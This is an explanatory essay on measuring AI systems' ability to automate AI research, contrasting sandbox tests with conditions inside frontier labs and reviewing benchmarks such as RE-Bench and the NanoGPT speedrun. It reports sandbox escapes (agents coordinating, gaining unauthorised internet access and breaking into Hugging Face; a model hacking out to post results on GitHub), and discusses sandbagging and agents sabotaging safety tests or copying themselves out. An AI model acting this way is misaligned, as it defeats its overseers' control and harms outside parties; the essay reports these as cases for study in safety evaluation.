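# Judging dangerous AI research capability by conditions inside frontier labs

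## AI that does AI research, and where it can be tested

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, inventing training methods and designing better chips. Much of it takes place in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher.

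I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human being would set off an "intelligence explosion". People can now check how much of a researcher's job a given model can do, either in a closed test, usually with limited computing power and no human help, or inside the lab itself, where models work beside expert staff on private code. The two settings can give different results, and much of AI safety policy depends on which one a company or regulator uses.

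### What the research consists of

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers until the model's output is good, which can take three months or more for the largest models. Researchers look for changes to the data, code or procedure that yield a better model. As OpenAI describes it, researchers design a change, write evaluations to judge the resulting model, write the infrastructure for testing it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then merge the change into the training run of a core model. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

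OpenAI sorts the work that its AI systems now do using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task. O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists is too coarse for tracking automation. Its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could mean almost anything. Epoch AI's version lists over sixty tasks in six phases. The last column of the table below applies the phases to an invented project to make a small language model train faster.

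| Phase | What it covers | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Pick training speed over better data and give it a week |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Guess that larger adjustments early in training would help, and plan a fair comparison |
| Build | Code and datasets | Rewrite the training script |
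| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Start the training run, watch for crashes, restart it |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Work out whether the minutes saved are real or luck |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Tell the team that trains the large model |

The "Run" phase involves more work in a frontier lab than the small project suggests. Besides watching training runs for trouble, the lab has to keep large clusters of machines healthy and its public service running.

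The phases also differ in how readily AI takes them over. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. All of them expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. High-level planning took up little of their time, but their projects depended on it. OpenAI's records from 2026 fit this picture so far. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of AI output in January, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. This probably understates planning, because a decision that commits a month of computing power may take one sentence to write down.

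### One small task

Suppose the training script for the small model takes an hour to reach a fixed quality on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for most AI training. A researcher asks an agent to shorten that time. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal. The model reads the instructions and the script, then writes a command. An ordinary program runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. The agent might raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the small model's numbers), find that the time falls to fifty-four minutes, and keep the change. It might then try another change that crashes the script, read the error message and undo it. After forty tries, it stops with the training time down to thirty-eight minutes.

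An affordance is anything the setting gives the agent to work with, such as the GPU, the time limit, the script, internet access, a hint about what has worked before, or a colleague who answers questions. The same model will do better or worse as these change. For example, an agent with internet access could look up a published recipe for fast training instead of having to rediscover it by trial and error.

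A sandbox is a closed computing environment that fixes what an agent can do. It lets testers compare models on equal terms and should keep agents away from outside computers, but agents sometimes get out. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

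The computing cost of the job has two parts. The inference budget pays for the tokens the agent reads and writes, and experiment compute is the computing power used by the training runs it starts. Suppose each of the forty tries uses fifty cents' worth of tokens and an hour of GPU time at two dollars. Inference then costs $20 and the experiments cost $80. If the agent makes the same forty tries on a model that costs a thousand times as much to train, inference still costs about $20, but the experiments cost $80,000. A tester can provide a large inference budget but little experiment compute, and the agent will then propose many changes with no way to check them. Working on small models saves money, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much cheap experiments reveal about what works at the largest scale.

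### Models that the public cannot use yet

The agent in the example could run on a model that the public can't buy. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, found that labs often use new models for AI research before releasing them. This is partly because staff can try a model as soon as it works at all, while customers wait for a finished product and safeguards against misuse. Labs can also put an improved model back into the research process almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

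Companies also have a commercial motive to use their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that customers deal with a model at arm's length, while a company can give the same model access to its own sensitive data and infrastructure. Automating scarce expertise gives a company an advantage over competitors, and some applications are too strategically important or too risky to open to outsiders. Lab staff also know their models' weaknesses and can choose tasks accordingly.

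A frontier lab can have a trained model for months before releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent Anthropic models that were still unreleased in early November 2026. The oldest had finished training in July.

### More work done, and faster progress

Automation is the share of research work that AI does. Epoch AI grades it for each task on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement), and acknowledges that the grades are subjective. Acceleration is the factor by which AI progress speeds up because AI does research work. One can be high while the other is low.

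Suppose a team's research cycle lasts ten days. The researchers spend the first day writing code, the training run takes eight days, and they spend the last day reading the results and deciding what to try next. Then an agent takes over the coding and finishes it in minutes. AI now does half of the team's two days of work, but the cycle still takes nine days, so progress is only about 11% faster.

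The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science. If AI takes over a share *p* of the time that a cycle takes, and does that share *s* times as fast as before, then

acceleration = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the example *p* is 0.1, so even an infinitely fast coder would make the team at most 1.11 times as fast. Without the eight-day wait, *p* would be 0.5 and the limit would be 2 times. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has similarly reasoned that if other work takes half the time and is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the output.

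Acceleration rises steeply as *p* approaches 1. With very large *s*, a *p* of 0.9 gives an acceleration of 10, and a *p* of 0.99 gives 100, so automating the last few tasks adds the most. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, see this as a growing incentive for labs to hand over the steps people still do. A small acceleration when half the work is automated is therefore weak evidence about what comes later. The formula also treats research as one fixed sequence of steps, but a team with spare GPUs could run several cycles in parallel, and one good idea from an agent might be worth more than all the hours the agent saved.

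Companies' own figures mostly measure work rather than progress. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with such metrics. According to The Indian Express, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

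The first number is relative to working without AI and comes from informal polls and interviews. The second is relative to the pace before October 2025, when AI was already helping. Despite the different baselines, the speed-up in progress is almost certainly much smaller than the speed-up staff report in their own work.

### The feared outcome

People worry that AI research could speed itself up, because better AI systems would act as a larger and faster research workforce that builds still better systems. Chan and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of advances into months or less. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this prospect because alignment, the work of making models follow human intentions and values, might not speed up at the same rate. People would also do less of the research themselves, and so lose both the opportunities and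 the expertise to notice that something had gone wrong. A model with goals its makers never intended could then influence the training of its successor, and each successor would be more capable than the last. People disagree about how likely any of this is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an argument by Erdil and Barnett that automating AI research alone would probably not accelerate AI progress. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed widely about the odds of an intelligence explosion, but most agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

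### Where research ability shows

To find out what a model can do with the hour-long training script described earlier, a tester builds a sandbox with the script, one GPU, an eight-hour limit, and no internet or human help. The score is the number of minutes the agent saves. The tester repeats the run ten times to separate skill from luck, tests other models under the same conditions, and may also pay a human engineer to try. The result measures what the model does alone under these conditions. Toner and colleagues value benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, for their detail and reproducibility. They also value them as early signs, because a model has an ability before anyone regularly uses it.

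A sandbox test only works for tasks that fit in the sandbox and can be scored. Toner and colleagues divide research work into four levels, rising from engineering to conducting experiments, ideation and strategy, and in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. A realistic test of ideation or strategy would need codebases, datasets and records of past experiments. Labs keep theirs private, and public ones may be in the model's training data, in which case a good score could partly reflect memorization. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model (training it a little further) with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

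Inside a lab, the same job might begin with a researcher starting four agents in the morning, one of them on the training script, which is now part of the company's private code. Before lunch she sees that this agent is pursuing a gain that would disappear on a larger model, and she redirects it. In the afternoon she moves the remaining work into a larger run. Someone observing this work over months can collect usage logs, new code, counts of experiments and staff's own estimates, and can track how fast the company's models improve. This evidence comes from research that people actually needed, and it can cover any of the six phases.

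It does not isolate the model's contribution, though. The afternoon's result came partly from the agent and partly from the researcher who redirected it. Other things also change at the same time. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter rose in 2026 along with the use of agents, but its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

This kind of evidence comes through the company, and only after a lab has already put an ability to work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that outsiders find it hard to judge the pace of progress because most research happens within the frontier labs. METR got access inside Anthropic for its assessment and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that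 METR had found most informative in reaching them.

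## The argument for taking conditions inside a lab as the baseline

If sandbox tests and evidence from inside a lab gave the same answer, the sandbox would be enough, since it is much easier to use. The argument for expecting different answers, and for going by the lab's, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger is a speed-up of frontier AI progress.
2. That speed-up would happen first where companies build frontier models.
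3. Agents there have affordances that sandboxes lack.
4. These affordances raise what agents achieve.
5. So a sandbox result can understate the capability that matters.

Anyone who accepts this argument should judge a model against the internal baseline, the ordinary working conditions of a frontier lab. The conclusion is only that a sandbox result *can* understate capability. The premises leave out things in a lab that make an agent's work harder, such as badly documented code.

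### Three meanings of "realistic"

Someone who calls a test unrealistic may mean that an ordinary user would never work under those conditions. A customer gets the released model, pays for tokens and has no access to the developer's computers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that companies often restrict released models further, for example by limiting internet access or the ability to run code. If the worry is that customers will use a model for fraud, a test should copy these conditions.

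The complaint may instead be that real work is messier than the test. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, release a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through Apple's review. It succeeded after one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Developing the app, the only part that a test of coding alone would have covered, cost $25 in tokens, while repeatedly checking whether the review had finished cost about $975.

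A test may also not resemble the place where the harm would arise. A dangerous speed-up in AI research would arise inside a frontier lab, just as fraud would arise at the customer's desk. The work in the app experiment was very realistic, but nothing in the experiment resembled a lab's computing power or private code.

A test setting can be generous by a customer's standards but ordinary for a lab. Suppose a tester lets a hundred agents work together for a week on the training script from the earlier example. Hardly any customer would pay for that. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to a company figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. A hundred agents is about a third of one percent of that total. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's agents work on many projects at once and the total doesn't show how many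 a single project gets. Still, a setting's rarity among customers is no reason to reject it in a test of what a lab could do.

Safety filters are a similar case. Customers never get a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, but lab staff may work with one. Testing a model without the filters may therefore be quite realistic for the lab, even though it is unrealistic for customers.

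### The gap between lab and sandbox

Let S(model, setting) stand for what an agent achieves when it runs on a given model in a given setting. The argument concerns the difference

gap = S(model, lab) − S(model, sandbox)

with the same model, task and scoring on both sides. If the gap is positive, the sandbox understates what the lab would get. If it is negative, the sandbox overstates it.

The training script shows how the gap can go in either direction. Here S is the number of minutes the agent cuts from an hour-long training run. All the figures are invented.

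| Setting | Minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Sandbox with one GPU and public code | 10 |
| The same sandbox with fifty GPUs | 14 |
| The same sandbox with the lab's records of past experiments | 12 |
| The same sandbox with both | 25 |
| Lab, with both, but inside shared private code | 7 |

Extra GPUs alone add only 4 minutes, because the agent soon runs out of good ideas to test. The lab's records alone add 2, because the agent has good ideas but can test only a few of them. Together they add 15. Then the agent moves into the lab's code, where colleagues edit the same files and every change has to pass other teams' checks. This reduces its saving by 18 minutes, to 7, so the gap is 7 − 10 = −3 and the sandbox result overstates what the lab would get. If working in the shared code had reduced the saving by 10 minutes instead, the gap would have been +5.

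Adding up the gains from each affordance alone therefore doesn't give the full gap. A tester who tries one affordance at a time would see gains of 4 and 2 minutes and might conclude that affordances hardly matter. But the value of the GPUs depends on what else is in the sandbox. They add 4 minutes to the bare sandbox and 13 to one that already has the records. Similarly, a colleague who knows which checks matter is of little use in a clean sandbox but could help a lot in the shared code.

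Kapoor and colleagues find that existing benchmarks both overestimate and underestimate what AI agents can do. If a task is precise enough to score automatically, developers can train a model on similar tasks, so a high score may not carry over to vaguer work. But an agent can also fail because of obstacles that have little to do with its ability, such as a limit on how often it may use a website, or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors). In a lab, staff could clear such an obstacle in a minute.

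A model could perform better inside the lab than in the sandbox even if both offered exactly the same affordances. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone who relies on a low score has to allow for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. A model that sandbagged in tests but worked normally for its developer would look weaker than it is.

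The expression also keeps the model fixed, but an outside tester often has only the public model while the lab already uses a newer one. The full difference then has two parts:

S(new, lab) − S(public, sandbox) = [S(new, lab) − S(new, sandbox)] + [S(new, sandbox) − S(public, sandbox)]

The first bracket is the gap as defined above, and only a change of setting can close it. The second is the new model's lead on the same test. Outsiders could measure that lead in an ordinary sandbox if the company gave them early access. A complaint that "the public tests are behind" could be about either part, and the two need different remedies.

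### What supports each premise

Most of the published support comes from work on how companies should govern their internal models. Test design is a side issue in that work, so the argument rests on several sources that each support only part of it.

The case for treating a speed-up as the danger is mainly that it could leave governments and developers too little time to adapt. Stix and colleagues point out that over the past decade outsiders could see AI progress and roughly predict it, which gave them a chance to prepare. If AI research began to speed itself up, those predictions could fail. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, call this problem adaptation lag. Governments might learn of a dangerous capability too late to respond, and developers might not have time to test new safeguards before they needed the next ones. The paper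 came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and it describes the mechanisms behind such rapid progress as speculative.

Agents don't have to be able to do all of the research themselves to accelerate it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If METR is right, a test without human help measures the wrong thing. It shows whether an agent can do research alone, but a lab could speed up before then by having researchers and agents work together.

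Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent with unintended goals could sabotage safety tests inside a lab even if progress continued at its present pace. Conditions inside the lab would still be the right baseline, but a score for research ability would not be enough. The tester would also need to know how well the agent can deceive the people and programs that monitor it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post, supports assessing danger inside the lab. It argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own and try to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. Many company safety policies at the time centred on testing models before public release. METR accepted that this approach makes sense for cars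 and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but compared powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone deploys a product.

METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also asked for better forecasts, internal monitoring and more disclosure. These requests cover when to test and what to do besides testing. A company could meet the request for earlier tests with a small sandbox, one GPU and no human help, so the post gives little support to the claim that such a sandbox understates capability.

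Later events fit METR's warning. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, from July 2026, covers two incidents involving unreleased models. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the public code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI took the model down, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. These cases show that a model can do harm before release, but not that research sped up.

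The best evidence of a speed-up inside a lab is METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the company's acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that from public models alone, one could still have argued that progress had kept its old pace apart from a single jump, but that this argument no longer worked once METR's data on unreleased models came in.

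We would expect this if the speed-up starts inside labs, but the evidence comes from a single company. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index of benchmark scores covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

Stix and colleagues expect that the commercial motives for internal use could even lead a company to keep its best research models to itself. Delaney and colleagues add that releasing a model that speeds up AI research would also help competitors.

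Stix and colleagues support the premise about affordances with a detailed list, but they call their account speculative because no public evidence existed in April 2025. They sort affordances by the permissions an agent might have. It could read private code and research results and use the same large computing clusters as staff. It could write the code that trains its successors. It could also act on its own output, for instance by merging that code into the company's codebase, changing datasets or directing other agents.

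They also introduce two terms. Privileged access is the ability to use a model before outsiders can, and it might extend to the whole company, selected teams, a few leaders or other AI systems. Privileged application is how those insiders use the model, from help with small queries to work as a virtual colleague with its own projects. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses a similar term, privileged tasks, for work that shapes a developer's research or infrastructure, such as AI R&D, model evaluation and generating training data. A tester can copy a privileged application by setting a research task, but it is much harder to copy the computing clusters and private code that go with it.

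By 2026 the list had become less speculative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that companies often let internal models work with high autonomy, use sensitive systems and directly affect the development of future models.

The claim that more affordances improve results has the least support in these works. Stix and colleagues write only that more affordances may make a system better at difficult tasks. Pistillo and colleagues reason that an agent with more affordances can run more and larger experiments and deploy more sub-agents. But this describes only what the agent could attempt, and many bad experiments can be worth less than one good one. Testing this claim requires experiments that vary the affordances while keeping the model the same.

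Delaney and colleagues come closest to the conclusion. They note that public benchmarks may not capture how capable a model is in the codebase and infrastructure it has access to, and they recommend that companies also report what share of software engineering tasks the model can solve in their real codebase. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* likewise warns that differences between test environments and real research could make tests less informative. Neither warning specifies the direction of the gap, so both would still be true if a model did worse in a company's real codebase than on a benchmark.

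Clymer and colleagues define a threshold by conditions inside a lab. They say agents "automate most internal research and engineering" when a lab would lose more productivity by giving up agents in its software research than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No sandbox score could establish whether a lab has reached that point, because it depends on what the staff do, how much computing power they have and how well the agents fit into their work. Clymer and colleagues don't present this as a criticism of sandbox tests, but a company that adopted their definition would have to use something close to the internal baseline.

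### Copies outside the lab

The obvious weakness in the premise about place is that models can leave the lab. A thief could steal one, a company could publish one for anyone to download, or an agent could copy itself to an outside server. Delaney and colleagues list automated AI R&D among the things an adversary could do with stolen weights, the numbers that make up a model. If research can speed up anywhere, there is no special reason to take a lab's conditions as the baseline.

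Clymer and colleagues define another threshold for this kind of case. Agents cross it if they can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. They define "little" as less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Taken literally, that is an enormous amount, so they probably mean a hundredth of what those developers use. This threshold may be higher than the one about internal research, and AI may never reach it if improvement through software alone, with little computing power, turns out to be impossible.

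A thief would get the model but not the lab's chips or staff. How much that matters depends on how far computing power limits research. In an interview cited by Pistillo and colleagues, the AI researcher Noam Brown said there would probably be less progress than there is today if the world's most brilliant people all joined one frontier company but had a hundredth of the computing power. This is one expert's informal judgement, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives it some support, since checking that a new method works at large scale may often take much more computing power than its inventors first used. However, the study relied on open models, so it missed the labs' private innovations, and only some of the papers it covered included a large-scale check.

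The same study suggests that the disadvantage may vary with the kind of research. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, generally uses far more computing power than the later adjustments known as post-training. Outsiders with a copied model might therefore make progress on post-training but lack the computing power for pre-training research. A government with its own data centres would be less constrained and could soon run a stolen model under conditions much like a lab's.

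The premise holds only for a speed-up at the frontier, which would probably start in the labs because they have the newest models and the means to test large changes. A dangerous catch-up could start elsewhere. For that danger, a sandbox with little computing power and no expert help matches a thief's conditions fairly well, and a high score there should be more alarming than the same score in a lab, because many more people could reproduce it.

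### Tests more generous than a lab

A defender of sandboxes could answer that testers should just grant generous affordances, as they do in an upper-bound setting, a test meant to find the most a model could do. Kapoor and colleagues recommend such tests as early warnings, because something a model can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. They let people step in when an agent gets stuck on an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and they accept high costs for a single run. In one of their examples, an Anthropic experiment, agents built a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a machine, for about $20,000.

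If the tester grants at least as much of everything as the lab has, and extra affordances never hurt, then

S(model, upper-bound setting) ≥ S(model, lab)

and a low score would be real reassurance about the lab. The difficulty is to grant at least as much of everything. An outside tester might spend lavishly on tokens and still have no access to the lab's private code or its records of failed experiments. Because of the interactions described earlier, one missing affordance can make the others look nearly useless. With fifty GPUs but no records, the invented agent saved 14 minutes, and with both it saved 25. A company could fill in the missing pieces for a tester, but the test would then be a copy of the internal baseline with some extras.

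Upper-bound test conditions can also be far more favourable than those in a lab. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that sessions with Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A tester who answered every question immediately would remove most of that delay and could get more out of the model than Anthropic's own staff do. A high score in that test would be a warning about what a better-organised lab might achieve later, but not evidence that Anthropic gets this much from the model now.

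Rare successes make the comparison harder still. Kapoor and colleagues note that one success under good conditions may say little about a typical attempt. Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an agent has a 2% chance of success on each try, a customer who tries once will almost certainly fail, but a lab that runs a hundred tries has an 87% chance of at least one success. If an automatic check can pick out the success, as with a training script that either gets faster or doesn't, the lab can use an unreliable agent as if it were fairly reliable. The lab can then get, in an ordinary week, a result that a customer would see as an extreme best case. This doesn't work when checking is expensive. For example, a lab can't train a hundred large models to find out which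 of a hundred research directions was right.

### Measuring the model or the company

Taking conditions inside a lab as the baseline also makes it harder to assess the model itself. The same model would probably get a different S(model, lab) in two labs if one had ten times as many GPUs as the other. Good staff would raise the score too. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same problem on a small scale, because once people may help an agent, it becomes hard to say which part of the result is the agent's.

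A comparison inside the lab can separate the two, at least in principle:

model's contribution = S(staff with model, lab) − S(staff without model, lab)

If a team cuts 26 minutes from the training run with agents and 20 without them, the agents account for only 6 of those minutes. Delaney and colleagues recommend such controlled comparisons, in which people alone, AI alone and mixed teams work on matched tasks. But a lab that competes for speed has little reason to make its researchers work without AI for weeks, and short comparisons would favour tasks that people can finish quickly. METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff for eleven weeks, and its estimate of how much AI contributed to the acceleration was still very uncertain.

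Whether mixing model and company is a flaw depends on the purpose. An evaluator ranking ten models should test them all in the same sandbox, because differences between the labs behind them would distort the comparison. But finding out whether AI research is about to speed up requires the combined result, since the speed-up would come from the model, the chips and the staff together. Stix and colleagues observe that AI R&D is both a capability of a system and something people use it for. A sandbox mainly tests the capability, but the danger also depends on the use.

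Two companies could then reach different verdicts on the same published model, and both could be right. A company would also have to reassess a model after buying a lot of chips, even if the model had not changed.

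## Computing power: what a test grants and what a lab spends

More chips can change what the same model achieves in a lab, but how much depends on how the lab uses them. The lab can run more agents for longer, which uses inference budget, or give the agents more and larger training runs, which uses experiment compute. Many tests state a single time limit or dollar total for both, which makes it hard to tell whether inference budget or experiment compute limited the agent.

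### What each budget buys

An agent with a larger inference budget can think longer about one idea, come up with more ideas, or share the work among copies of itself. Experiment compute shows it which ideas work. In the earlier example, each attempt to speed up the training script used 50 cents' worth of tokens and $2 of GPU time. With *I* dollars for tokens and *E* dollars for experiments, the number of ideas the agent can both work out and test is

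n = min(*I*/0.5, *E*/2)

With $100 for tokens and $40 for GPU time, the agent could work out 200 ideas but test only 20. Another $100 for tokens would help only if the agent used it to choose those 20 more carefully, while another $40 for GPU time would double the number of tests. With $400 for GPU time, the agent could test all 200 ideas, and tokens would become the limit.

This assumes that one run is enough to test an idea, but training results vary by chance. If σ is the standard deviation of that variation, and the agent runs the old and the new script *k* times each, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is

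σ√(2/*k*)

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs, so an agent that has used up the large gains needs about four times the experiment compute to confirm each gain half as large.

At some point, spending more on computing power stops helping. Running all the tasks in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built from real AI research projects, costs a little over $300 in tokens and about $360 in GPU time. The paper predicts, based on another study rather than its own test, that a GPU with more than 12 gigabytes of memory would let experiments finish sooner but hardly raise scores. This is plausible for small tasks on which the agent runs out of ideas before it runs out of time, but a large model wouldn't fit in 12 gigabytes.

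Testers often deal with inference by setting the token limit high enough that a model's success rate levels off, then reporting that rate. METR (2026) points out in a July note on metrics that this breaks down if the rate never levels off. The result then depends on how much the tester thinks it reasonable to spend, and a lab may think it reasonable to spend far more. The tester could instead fix a score and report the least money a model needs to reach it, but that gives no figure for a model that never does.

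### RE-Bench: agents against experts

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is a set of closed AI R&D tasks that both agents and human experts have attempted. Each task is a machine-learning problem with a number to improve, and a good score requires experiments, coding skill and careful use of limited computing power. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, who worked on machines nearly identical to the agents' and could use language models. METR asked them to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight.

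Agents also had time budgets, but a longer budget didn't necessarily mean a longer run. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, METR took the better of two half-hour runs as the one-hour result and the best of eight as the four-hour result. The extra hours therefore went to new attempts, which couldn't build on earlier ones. METR left out one task on which models often did well by guessing lucky numbers, because taking the best of many attempts rewards luck.

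The extra attempts helped. With 16 hours per task, DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as an expert at the 28th percentile. But this only matched what o1, an OpenAI model from the same period, achieved in one hour, so 16 times as much time made up for the difference between the two models.

METR found that agents beat the experts on small time budgets and fell behind on large ones. This is probably because an agent can start trying changes at once, while a person first has to understand the code but keeps finding improvements after the agent has run out. A test with a short time limit therefore makes agents look better relative to people than a test with a long one. A lab can give either of them days, so results at long time limits matter more for the internal baseline.

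The human results are least reliable at 32 hours, because nobody worked that long. METR used the best of four experts' eight-hour attempts as the 32-hour result, and acknowledged that this might not show what people could do with more time. One expert working on the same problem for 32 hours could have used what she learned on the first day, so experts may have had a larger lead on long tasks than METR's figures suggest.

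### Spending $10,000 on one script

METR has since extended the comparison to much larger budgets and a harder problem. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In a July note that introduces a measure called the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) had agents start from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each run could last five days and cost up to $10,000 in tokens and GPU time, with 32 GPUs available throughout.

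The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people become better value than the agent. If *a*(*x*) is the speed-up the agent finds with *x* dollars and *h*(*x*) is the speed-up people find with the same money, the horizon is the *x* at which

*a*(*x*) = *h*(*x*)

METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two prolific contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. At that level of spending, it had found a speed-up of about 1.3%, the same as people would find for that money. It had reached about 1.5% by the end of its run. At METR's rate, people would have found about 4% for $10,000.

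The dollar figure depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people need $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR also left out the contestants' GPU costs, but these were small. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across a combined 25 records, or roughly $300 a record. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

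By contrast, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, partly because the agents had so many GPUs at hand and used them wastefully. METR expects that a better setup would make the same improvements cheaper, but doubts that it would raise the largest speed-up the agents reach. In earlier runs with a quarter as many GPUs, the agents waited longer between experiments and seemed slightly less ambitious. The extra GPUs thus let them use tokens about twice as fast, but did not lead to much better ideas to test.

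METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly and cheaply, but gets little from going back up the same tree. A better model can reach higher. In METR's runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar gain.

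METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review what the two best agents had found. He thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had produced around 650 versions of the script, most of them combinations of a few settings. A larger budget had produced many more attempts of the same sort. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also finds early evidence that it can't, though the paper addresses a broader question than how fast a script runs.

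### Runs that last for days

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives more weight to long runs. The company, which sells computing power, ran 18 models on another version of the NanoGPT contest, where the aim is to use fewer training steps. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents began at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. The table shows how much of this gap some agents closed. The 24-hour figures are calculated from the step counts.

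| Model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 28% | 34% | 3.4 days |
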